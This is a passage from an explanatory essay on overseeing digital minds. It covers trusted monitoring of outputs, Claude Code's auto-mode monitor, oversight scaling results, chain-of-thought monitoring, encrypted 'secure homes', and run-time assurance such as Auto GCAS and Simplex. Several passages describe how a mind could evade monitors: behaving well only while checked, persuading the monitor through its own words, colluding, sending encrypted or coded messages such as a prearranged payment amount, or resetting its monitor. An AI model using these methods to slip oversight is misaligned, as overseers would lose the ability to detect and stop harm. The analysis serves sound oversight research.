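# Trusted monitoring of outputs and actions as an alternative to reading a digital mind's internals

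## Judging a digital person by its actions instead of its thoughts

Trusted monitoring is a way to govern minds that are too powerful to trust without checks or too opaque to read. A reviewer whom the authorities have reason to trust examines the mind's outputs and actions, and nobody examines the thinking behind them. People already supervise one another mostly this way. A bank's compliance staff, for example, see customers' payments but not their thoughts. Trusted monitoring would extend this arrangement to minds that run as software, which may be far more capable than their reviewers and may also have the same claim to be left alone that a person has.

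A digital person is a mind running as software, such as an emulated human or an advanced AI, that counts as having a person's moral claims. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* is mainly about people like us, perhaps made by scanning and simulating a human brain. The companion *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes, widens the idea to any digital entity that has moral value and human rights and can deal with its surroundings at least as skilfully as people do today.

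Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and whether any current AI system counts as a digital person is unsettled. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) found that the evidence counts against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though much less strongly than it counts against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) found limited evidence in basic language models on every dimension it assessed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think the answer is not obvious, and that many popular accounts of consciousness leave room for some existing systems to be conscious to a degree. Even a clear finding of consciousness might not settle whether a system has moral status. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a system could be conscious without mattering morally, for instance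 if none of its experiences felt good or bad, and that some philosophers base moral status on things other than consciousness. Today's AI agents are useful evidence about monitoring either way, since a reviewer checks an agent's commands the same way whether or not the agent is conscious.

The overseer, which might be a state, a regulator or a data centre operator, is responsible for preventing serious harm by or to digital persons. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers, because an owner could create, imprison or mistreat a digital mind there without anyone outside noticing.

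Internals are the states and intermediate steps of a mind's computation. An output is anything that leaves that computation, such as a message, a payment, or a command to a machine. Cold Takes describes how a digital person with a job could answer email from a virtual office, join video calls, or pilot a robot with the signals that would otherwise move a hand. A message to another digital person on the same server is also an output, even though nothing physical moves.

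Three things can rule out reading a digital mind's internals, even though that looks like the more direct way to learn what it intends. We may not know how to interpret them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) found no broad and reliable technique for logging an AI system's beliefs and goals. Encryption may hide them, as in the scheme described in *Secure homes for digital people*, which keeps a mind's state encrypted and releases only its outputs. Or the person may have a right to keep its thoughts private.

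Methods for interpreting a digital mind's internals may improve. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed the available methods with the help of 25 expert interviews. According to the report, developers have started to use simple techniques for reading internals in some products, but the more advanced ones are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

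Philosophers have long argued over how much behaviour alone can reveal about a mind. Chalmers contrasts two programmes from the 1970s for working out a stranger's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson's interpreter is given only the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis's is given every physical fact, including those about the brain. Behaviour-only programmes have since lost favour, and they seem to ignore a lot of information that would help explain a mind. A monitor, however, has the smaller job of determining whether a particular payment or command would do serious harm. It can often do this without a theory of the sender, but not always, because the same transfer of files may be a backup or a theft, depending on who authorised it.

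### The steps of trusted monitoring

An untrusted system is a mind or program whose good intentions nobody has established. The label is no accusation, and a perfectly decent digital person could carry it for years. A trusted monitor is a reviewer that the overseer has good reason to think is not working against it. The monitor may be a person, a simple program or another AI. In outline, the process runs like this:

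1. The untrusted system produces an output, say an order to a chemical supplier. Where the arrangement allows, the order waits before it takes effect.
2. The trusted monitor examines the order and passes it, blocks it or refers it for careful scrutiny.
3. Someone better placed to judge, perhaps a chemist with an hour to spare, looks closely at the orders that the monitor referred. There are never enough such hours. The amount available is the audit budget, and it usually covers only a small share of outputs.
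4. The overseer acts on the result. It releases the order, refuses it, restricts the sender or opens an investigation.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a commercial system that works in roughly this way. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files, and users approved nearly everything. In auto mode, a separate AI model, the monitor, does the approving. Reading files and editing the user's own project need no review. Most other commands go to the monitor, which first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the answer is no, the monitor reasons through the command before making a final decision. The agent receives an explanation for any blocked command and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row,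 or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces auto mode as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14.

The audit budget limits that design in two ways. Slow reasoning takes computing time, so the monitor uses it only on commands that the quick check has flagged, and the user's attention is scarcer still. The example may not carry over fully to digital persons, because Anthropic tuned the monitor to catch agents that are overeager or honestly mistaken. A mind that is determined to get a harmful output through, and knows roughly what the monitor looks for, is harder to catch.

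### Why the monitor is often the weaker party

An overseer would like a monitor at least as capable as the mind under review, but it is hard to establish whether such a monitor can be trusted. Bostrom and Shulman observe that even when an AI is trustworthy, humans would find this hard to verify, especially if the AI is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. Such a system could behave well for as long as it thought someone was checking. An engineer can read a short program line by line. A modest AI model with a long service record offers less assurance than that, but it probably has fewer ways of deceiving its owners than a more capable model does. The overseer therefore tends to use the simpler system as the monitor.

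Their discussion of "treaty bots", AI systems that rival powers might use to enforce an agreement, raises the same difficulty. If the two powers build the bot together, the more sophisticated one may plant a flaw that the other cannot detect. If the less sophisticated power builds it and the other only inspects it, that risk shrinks, but the builder may be unable to make a bot good enough for the task. An overseer picking a monitor has much the same choice between a capable reviewer it cannot trust and a trusted one that may miss things.

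Studies can partly measure how much a weaker reviewer misses. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between unequal players and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. The reviewers form a chain in which a trusted system checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in a debating game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. The chances were lower still for stronger systems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an experiment with a similar pattern, in which weak language models judged strong ones successfully in some settings but failed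 once the gap grew too large.

These numbers are discouraging, but they come from contests against an opponent, and much ordinary monitoring is easier than that. Even a weak monitor can spot a payment to a blacklisted account. The gap in ability matters when the harm lies in consequences the monitor cannot foresee, such as those of an order for several unremarkable chemicals or a software update with one subtle flaw. Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a floor for oversight, useful when harmful actions are plainly incriminating but insufficient by itself. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about whether watching actions, even with the power to block or undo suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm.

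### Written reasoning

Some AI systems write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act. UK AISI counts this text as one of four things an overseer can watch, alongside a model's internal activations (the numerical signals inside the network), its actions in the world and its communication with other AI systems. Activations are clearly internals, and actions and communications are clearly outputs. A chain of thought is harder to classify because it is readable text, like many outputs, but the system produces it as a step towards its own answer.

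Chalmers compares a model's chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, where each spoken step feeds into the next. It has serious faults as a record of thought, because models often misstate the reasons for what they say and the text is likely to leave out much of what goes on inside them. Taylor still considers it the most informative signal that AI monitors currently have.

Chains of thought are valuable partly because models have little control over them, unlike a letter or a sales pitch, which the sender composes for effect. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a study in which reasoning models almost always failed to steer their chains of thought. This may not last. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor if training puts enough pressure on them, so it tries to avoid grading them. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief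 on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise advises developers, other things equal, against training the text to "look nice". Developers might also adopt designs that reason entirely in internal states, which would leave no text to read.

Written reasoning is an intermediate step in a computation, so it belongs with the internals until the mind sends it to somebody. After that, it is an output like any other message. An encrypted mind would hide its unsent reasoning along with the rest of its internals. A digital person might also reasonably object to a stranger reading it, as most people would object to a stranger going through their rough notes.

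A monitor can work without reading an agent's reasoning. Anthropic shows its monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's own words, because the agent could use them to talk the monitor into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic tried including the agent's words and the results of its commands, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions. But this kind of monitor would miss a model whose actions look harmless while its reasoning reveals bad intent. Someone would have to read the reasoning to catch it.

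### One million digital persons

Suppose an overseer is responsible for one million digital persons who each produce 100 outputs a day, for a total of 100 million. If ten of those daily outputs are seriously harmful, the base rate (the share of all outputs that are seriously harmful) is one in ten million.

Careful human review of every output is infeasible at this scale. A reviewer who spends one minute on each output can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so the overseer would need more than 200,000 reviewers, about one for every five digital persons. If 1,000 reviewers checked outputs at random, they would cover just under 0.5% of the traffic. They would find a harmful output about once every three weeks, and about 200 others would get through in that time.

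A trusted monitor can check all 100 million outputs and send the reviewers only the suspicious ones. How much this helps depends on the monitor's error rates. Because harmful outputs are so rare, wrongly flagging even a tiny share of the harmless ones could take up all of the reviewers' time.

The figures are made up, and in some respects they are favorable to the overseer. Karnofsky thinks digital people might run thousands or even millions of times faster than humans, in which case 100 outputs a day would be very low. They could also copy themselves, and if many of the million were copies of one mind, they would share its weaknesses. An average of ten harmful outputs a day might then mean none for a year followed by several thousand in an afternoon.

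Any system that monitors actions raises the same questions, whether it is used in a bank, a nuclear plant or a server full of digital persons. Which rules can the monitor enforce from a record of outputs alone? How much do the reviewers' wages cost, how much delay does enforcement cause, and how many harmless acts does it block? Who checks the monitor, which may be careless, less capable than the minds it reviews, or colluding with them? What can the monitor not detect? Bostrom and Shulman raise the extreme possibility that an AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them there without any output ever showing it.

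## Encrypted homes for digital persons: what an overseer can still see

A digital person who does not control the hardware they run on is vulnerable to whoever does. The operator could copy the person's code and run any number of copies in horrible conditions. In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes rewriting the code so that the person keeps control even when an attacker has all of the code. This protection would also keep out an overseer with good intentions.

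The person would live in a virtual home, a simulated environment that only they control. They decide what the home looks like, which messages to hear and how to hear them. They may visit a world that runs on someone else's server, but they can limit what they experience there and quickly retreat. They can pause themselves for as long as they like, or permanently. Nobody outside can tamper with their mental state or simulated body. Christiano adds a right to a single timeline, meaning that nobody may copy the person or return them to an earlier state without permission. The scheme does not stop the operator from switching the machine off.

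### Hiding the data and hiding the program

The design combines two kinds of cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that it cannot read. In a toy version, a client wants an operator to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. The client adds 100 to the first and 200 to the second, then sends 105 and 207. The operator returns the total, 312, and the client subtracts 300 to get 12. Fully homomorphic encryption handles both addition and multiplication, with a reusable key, and those two operations are enough to build any computation.

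The output of an encrypted computation is also encrypted, so someone needs the key to read it. This works for a client who sends a question to a cloud server and decrypts the reply on a laptop. But a digital person runs on the server itself and has no separate device for decryption. If the operator holds the key, it can read the person's thoughts, and if nobody holds it, nobody outside can understand anything the person says.

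Obfuscation offers a solution. An obfuscated program takes ordinary inputs and gives ordinary outputs, but someone who has the whole program still cannot work out what happens in between. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes this in *Obfuscation* as hiding the code rather than the data. A programmer can therefore put a secret key inside the program, which will use the key only as the programmer chose.

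Cryptographers proved in 2001 that a perfect version of this is impossible, because having a program's code always reveals something beyond its outputs. The usual substitute is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof that, for efficient obfuscators, this guarantee is equivalent to the best obfuscation possible.

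### The controller, step by step

Indistinguishability obfuscation applies to a circuit, which takes an input, gives an output and stops. A person carries on for years. Christiano's solution is to divide the person's life into short steps. At each step there is a state, which holds the whole contents of the mind and the home. An ordinary program C would turn the current state and any new input into the next state and an output:

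(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Christiano wraps C in an obfuscated controller that contains a secret key. The operator stores only an encrypted and signed version of the state, and passes it to the controller along with the next input. The controller then does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the stored state. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the check fails if the operator has changed anything.
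2. It decrypts the state.
3. It computes one step of the person's life, which gives a new state and an output.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
5. It releases the new state, still encrypted, together with the output.

The state is readable only between the second and fourth steps, inside a program the operator cannot see into. An operator would have to forge a signature to edit a memory or insert a pain. Messages and sensations from outside can enter only as inputs, and the home controls how they are processed.

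The home's software is a weak point. An attacker could try trillions of malicious inputs to find one that makes the home leak the occupant's code. Christiano thinks this would defeat a home built with modern software engineering unless it were extremely simple, though he expects secure homes to be easier to write, in the long run, than fast enough cryptography. An attacker might also persuade the occupant to hand over the code. The occupant could give up the ability to inspect it, but he doubts that would protect them from enough persuasion.

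### What the encryption costs

Christiano guesses that obfuscation makes a program about ten billion times slower, so one second of a person's life would take more than 300 years to compute. He would therefore obfuscate only a small controller and run most of the mind under homomorphic encryption, with the controller verifying and decrypting the results. He guesses that homomorphic encryption will end up 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing, and the very specific structure of a brain simulation may allow further shortcuts. He would not be surprised if the whole scheme eventually slowed the simulation by only a factor of two, though he also finds 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

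The table converts these slowdowns into waiting times for a person who would run at human speed without encryption.

| Source of the figure | Slowdown | Time needed to live one day |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's hope for the whole scheme | 2 | 2 days |
| Christiano's guess for homomorphic encryption | 100 to 1,000 | 100 days to 2.7 years |
| Homomorphic encryption of a language model, 2026 | very roughly 10,000 or more | 27 years or more |
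| Christiano's guess for obfuscation | 10 billion | 27 million years |

The 2026 figure is an estimate based on a test in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that ran Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, over an encrypted passage of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The test took 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 could read the model's roughly 16 gigabytes of weights in about five milliseconds, and processing the passage would probably not take much longer. This slowdown is consistent with an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, which reports that today's chips are thousands or even tens of thousands of times slower when computing on encrypted data.

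Homomorphic encryption is thus at least ten times slower than Christiano's long-run guess, but it is improving fast. Two months before the *TurboFHE* test, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a time of 366.4 seconds for the same model and passage length on one H100. Craig Gentry, whose 2009 paper is widely seen as proof that fully homomorphic encryption could work, expects further gains to come mainly from hardware. He says in *Homomorphic Technologies Could Process Still-Encrypted Data* (Communications of the ACM) that progress in algorithms has recently levelled off.

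Intel has built a specialised chip that performs encrypted operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. Both machines in that comparison are doing encrypted work. An unencrypted mind could also move to a faster chip, so the relative slowdown from encryption would shrink by less than those factors.

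Running a digital person under encryption would probably take more computation than running a language model of the same size. Fan and colleagues encrypt the passage but not the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An emulated brain would have connection strengths between neurons instead of weights. These hold much of what makes the person who they are, so they would need encryption too. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

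Fan and colleagues also assume an operator that runs the program faithfully but tries to spy on it. Christiano's operator may cheat, so his controller has to verify that the computation outside it was done correctly. He imagines the overhead of this verification being closer to twofold than a hundredfold.

Accuracy is another problem. The encryption in both Llama tests can only add and multiply, so programmers have to replace other functions with approximations that are accurate only over a limited range of values. Fan and colleagues set the ranges from sample text and add safety margins because an unusual input could still fall outside them. If one did, a chatbot might give a garbled answer, but a digital person's mind could be damaged.

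Obfuscation is much further from use. Buterin puts the running time of the best-founded methods at over λ¹⁰, where λ is a measure of security that cryptographers usually set at 100 or 120. Even λ = 100 gives 10²⁰, which suggests Christiano's ten billion was optimistic, although his figure is a slowdown, which is not quite the same as a running time. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) presents a design that needs far less computation but relies on less tested assumptions. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Buterin judges it still infeasible to run, though perhaps only a few improvements away from some uses. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) covers a third approach, which adds junk to a program and repeatedly reshuffles it. This approach has no clean mathematical proof of security, and Buterin calls it "a wild and risky bet".

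PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap for the Diamond iO project, suggests how much work remains. It aims for obfuscation at 64 bits or more in 2026. Christiano's controller would have to check a digital signature at every step, and an ordinary signature is several hundred bits long. The roadmap also includes a start on verifying SNARKs, which are short proofs that a long computation was done correctly. A small controller supervising a large encrypted mind would need something of that kind.

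The encryption would also have to stay secure for as long as the person exists, since an operator could save an encrypted state today and open it decades later if someone breaks the scheme. The encryption in the Llama tests relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems in this family. A group of cryptographers found the algorithm nowhere near practical against current US standards, but thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026).

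Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack gains its advantage only when a size parameter called the degree is extremely large. The US standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024. One benchmark by You and colleagues uses 65,536, and it is unclear whether the larger degree leaves homomorphic encryption more exposed.

### Rewinding, and hardware that counts

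Even perfect obfuscation cannot prevent copying. The operator can save the encrypted state, including its signature, and run it again later with a different input. Suppose the operator wants the person to sign a bad contract. It makes an offer, sees the person refuse, restores the saved state and tries another offer, up to a billion times given enough compute. Every attempt is a valid history, so the controller accepts them all, and the person remembers none of the earlier ones. The operator needs only one acceptance, so even a very cautious person is at risk. They may also have revealed secrets in a run they no longer remember.

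Christiano's answer is a small tamper-resistant device with its own secret key and a counter. The device signs every input together with the current count, then adds one to the count. The controller accepts an input only if the signed count matches the step the person has reached. If the operator restores the state from step 500 to try a new input, the operator needs a new signature for number 500, which the device won't produce because its counter has already passed 500. A person who wants a second copy can authorise one by naming another device for the copy to use.

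He also describes a version with simpler hardware, in which each device holds two secrets and will reveal only one. The person expects 100 such devices at each step. The controller turns the new input into a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret the operator must extract from one device. A different input would produce a different string, so the operator would need a secret that at least one device can no longer reveal. A third version replaces the devices with a small quantum computer. Christiano gives this idea at least 85% odds of working, but it would fail against anyone whose quantum computer could run the entire home.

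A trusted third party could do the counting instead, but every new input would then require a round trip to that party. If the overseer were the third party, it would know how many authorised timelines each person had, which is useful when a million digital persons might become a billion overnight. It could also freeze a person by refusing to sign, or help an operator rewind them.

### What remains visible

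An overseer with full access to the data centre would still have several things to look at:

- The inputs that the operator feeds to the controller. Some will be readable, but anyone who has exchanged keys with the occupant can send a message that only the occupant can open.
- Any output that leaves the home unencrypted, such as a payment or a command to a robot.
- Computing time, including how many steps the person has run and when they paused. Bian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe homomorphic programs as fundamentally constrained by the fact that the machine cannot see the data. It cannot take a shortcut when a value happens to be zero, for instance. A step of a given program should therefore take about as long whether the person is asleep or planning a murder.
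- Memory, meaning the size of the stored state and any request for more space.
- Energy use, which gives a rough check on how much computing is really going on.

The last three give some indication of a computation's scale but very little of its contents. They might expose an operator who claims to house 1,000 persons but draws enough power for 10,000. They would be unlikely to reveal a small mind that someone was mistreating inside a home. Christiano estimates that a home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations per second without adding much to the resources needed to run a human-like person, so a smaller mind could fit within normal resource use. If the operator gives each home a fixed allowance of resources, even a large hidden computation might not change the total used.

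The Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) notes that researchers have extracted readable data from a working homomorphic system through side channels, unintended physical traces such as timing or power use. An overseer who relied on side channels would still be reading internals, and anyone else with access to the building could do the same.

### Which outputs a monitor can still review

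Christiano lists encrypted conversations among the things the occupant may do at home. Two digital persons can exchange keys and then send each other messages that look like random numbers to everyone else. The monitor sees who wrote to whom, when, and how long each message was. If 80 of the 100 outputs each person produces per day were such messages, then in a population of one million, 80 million of the 100 million daily outputs would be unreadable, however capable the monitor was.

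Reviewing outputs still works when they must be readable to take effect. A bank needs an account number and an amount to move money, a chemical supplier has to know what to send, and a robot arm needs a command its motors can follow. Two digital persons could plan a poisoning in complete secrecy, but one of them would still have to order the poison or persuade somebody else to do so. This is a reason to put checks at the machines and laboratories that turn digital plans into physical acts.

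Some harms can happen entirely under encryption, where the overseer cannot see them. One digital person could threaten, defraud or torment another through encrypted messages. The victim can decrypt the messages they received and show them to the overseer, much as people report abusive messages today, but this doesn't help if the victim is too frightened to complain or does not know about the fraud. Nor can a being report abuse if somebody has created it inside a home and cut it off from the outside.

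An overseer could forbid sealed messages, but that would take away much of the privacy the home exists to provide, and two persons who had agreed on a code could still hide their meaning in ordinary sentences. The overseer could instead require an inspector that works inside the encryption, but the review would then no longer be limited to outputs.

### Whether an encrypted mind could be conscious

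All this matters much less if encryption removes the person and leaves only a calculation. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2025) argues that encryption probably does not remove the person. She assumes that an ordinary digital computer can be conscious and builds on a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

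A company could run emulated workers under homomorphic encryption and keep the key on hand to decrypt their work, which might include papers about consciousness. Since the company gets the same results as it would without encryption, it seems odd to claim that nobody experienced the work. The company could then move the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year from the computer. It is hard to believe that consciousness disappears at some particular centimetre and returns when the key comes back. If the workers' experience depended on whether the company destroyed the key, it would depend on a distant event that makes no difference to anything they do.

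Christiano's design keeps the key inside the controller, beside the mind, so a defender of encrypted homes needs only the first part of the argument. The case where the key is destroyed matters more to jessicata because of what it implies about physics. In that case, someone who knew the computer's complete physical state could not work out what the mind believed in any practical amount of time, although the mind itself would know. She sees three possibilities: facts about minds might be impossible to calculate efficiently even for someone who knew everything real, reality might have more computing power than physics does, or reality might contain information that physics leaves out. She finds the first least intuitive and leans towards one of the other two, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

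The commenter J Bostock finds the first option the most intuitive, and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute. Bostock also wonders whether the contents would be hard to extract, since encryption is a reversible mapping and an observer who can find a mind's causal structure in an ordinary computer might also find it in an encrypted one. In reply, jessicata says that the search for the right description is presumably intractable if the encryption works.

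Another commenter, Adele Lopez, would set consciousness aside and consider a simulated robot that knows facts about its surroundings. She expects many different mappings from physical states to the robot's knowledge to fit, which casts doubt on the assumption that each physical state has exactly one corresponding mental state. She suggests that in practice one can rule out the contrived mappings because they are so complicated to specify. Jessicata says the argument is mainly about beliefs anyway and might survive some of this indeterminacy.

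Neither commenter disputes the steps with the key. Their objections concern the implications for physics, which an overseer does not have to settle. If an encrypted mind can be conscious, then an encrypted computation with no known key and no readable output may be a person. An overseer who finds such a computation has no practical way to check before deciding whether to switch it off.

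## Aircraft safety monitors: what watching actions can enforce

An overseer who cannot read a mind may still be able to stop its commands before they do damage. Some fighter aircraft already carry software that can override the pilot to prevent a crash. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. Around the third call, the software took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, ending the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

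The software is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the official count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. *Auto GCAS*, by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these. The US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of its own jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

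Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the recovery. It does not assess whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented.

### Passing a command or replacing it

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a controller's commands while the machine is running. The controller may be a pilot, a neural network or any other system too complex for engineers to verify. The controller proposes a command, and the monitor either passes it unchanged or substitutes a safe one. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor must keep the machine safe and should change the proposed command as little as safety allows.

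The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which switches all control to a backup when danger is near. The backup can be very simple. On the F-16 it is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull of five times the force of gravity. Other designs change each command only as much as is needed to keep the machine safe. A car with this kind of filter would brake earlier and more gently than a Simplex car, but the filter usually needs more computing power.

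Engineers have to verify the monitor, and in most Simplex designs the backup too, but not the controller, so they can install a new version of the controller without repeating the proof. This would be a great advantage with digital persons, who learn and change every day, because an overseer could not keep up with re-verifying each mind after each new experience.

Someone still has to verify the monitor, a problem Hobbs and colleagues describe as "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would need verifying too. Supporters of Simplex address this by keeping the switching rule and the backup simple enough for people to check thoroughly.

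### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 30 metres per second, and full braking slows it by 6 metres per second every second. The rule is that the car must not hit the wall. The constraint set contains every combination of position and speed in which the car has not yet broken the rule. A car one metre from the wall at 30 metres per second is still in the constraint set, although it is certain to crash.

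The safe set is smaller. It contains only the states from which the car can go on obeying the rule for ever. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the braking rate, the car is in the safe set when:

d ≥ v² / (2b)

At 30 metres per second this gives 900 / 12, or 75 metres, so the monitor must act at least that far before the wall. At twice the speed it would need 300 metres.

Once the car is braking fully, each metre it travels shortens its stopping distance by one metre. If it had enough room to stop when it started braking, it still has enough room at every later point. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of states with this property forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside the set stays inside it.

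The 75-metre figure assumes a monitor that reacts instantly. Suppose instead that it checks the car every half second, and the controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. Just after a check, the controller could speed up for half a second, covering about 15 metres and reaching 31.5 metres per second. The car would then need almost 83 metres to stop, so the monitor has to act about 98 metres from the wall. A slower monitor must intervene earlier, and it will stop more drivers who were about to brake anyway.

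Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, ran into the same problem with a drone that follows another drone. While verifying the system with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, they found that the proof worked only if the time between the monitor's checks was no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its top speed to its lowest.

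An engineer can write a formula in advance for the safe set of a car approaching a wall. This is much harder for a jet above mountains, so Auto GCAS simulates the jet's recovery manoeuvre during the flight. It only has to simulate that one known manoeuvre, but its errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

### Why the controller's internals do not matter

Before each step, the monitor calculates where the proposed command would take the car. If the car would still be in the safe set, the monitor passes the command. Otherwise it brakes, which also keeps the car in the safe set. The car therefore ends the step in the safe set whatever the controller proposed, whether the controller is a careful driver, a faulty neural network or a saboteur. The same argument applies to every later step.

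In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) extend this approach to cases where even the backup controller may be faulty. A decision module always stores one complete plan that it has already checked, such as steering to the roadside and stopping. It adopts a new plan only if that plan passes the same check. If the check fails or takes too long, the machine follows the stored plan. They prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided the decision module is correct and starts with a safe plan.

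In a simulation of F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks alone were in control. With the decision module added, all 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

These guarantees depend on an accurate model of the machine. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, the car needs 150 metres to stop, and a monitor that allows 75 will brake too late. Engineers can allow for a range of conditions, but this makes the safe set smaller. Bad sensor data can make a monitor worse than having none. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its supporting systems and does not start a recovery if one has failed.

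Safety alone is also too easy to achieve because, as Mehmood and colleagues observe, a decision module could satisfy their theorem by rejecting every new plan. They therefore prove a second theorem about when the main controller keeps full control. For this, each of the main controller's commands must leave a safe way out, the backup controller must always find a safe plan if one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

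Auto GCAS's designers required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot and to prevent collisions. Interference matters because a pilot can switch Auto GCAS off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that a recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the recovery should not annoy them.

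### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Avoiding the ground is an unusually simple rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce in general. His monitor observes the steps of a program as it runs and stops the program if the next step would break the rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Three conditions follow for any rule it can enforce:

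1. The rule must judge each run of the program on its own, because the monitor observes only one run.
2. Later good behaviour must not be able to repair a violation. The program might stop at any time, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a repair.
3. Every run that breaks the rule must break it after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a reason to act.

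A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows at a definite point in the record of actions. Schneider's theorem is that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. "Never hit the wall" is a safety property because any crash happens at a particular moment.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it allows everything except sending. If a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and then tries to send another message, the monitor allows the first three steps and stops the program at the fourth. It doesn't need to inspect the contents of the file or the messages.

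The monitor must recognise every way of sending, including any that are, in Schneider's words, "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. A digital person who could not send messages might still communicate by making a payment of 17 dollars, if 17 was a code agreed beforehand. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor, since a program that could reset it to "no file read" could send anything.

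#### Leaks

An overseer here probably actually wants a rule that the file's contents must not leak. That rule concerns information flow, and it fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose a digital person who works at a hospital opens a patient's file and then writes to a friend, "See you at seven." If they would have written this whatever the file contained, the message reveals nothing. But they may have agreed with the friend to write "seven" if the patient had cancer and "eight" otherwise. The record of actions is the same in both cases. The cases differ in what the person would have written if the file had been different, which the monitor cannot observe.

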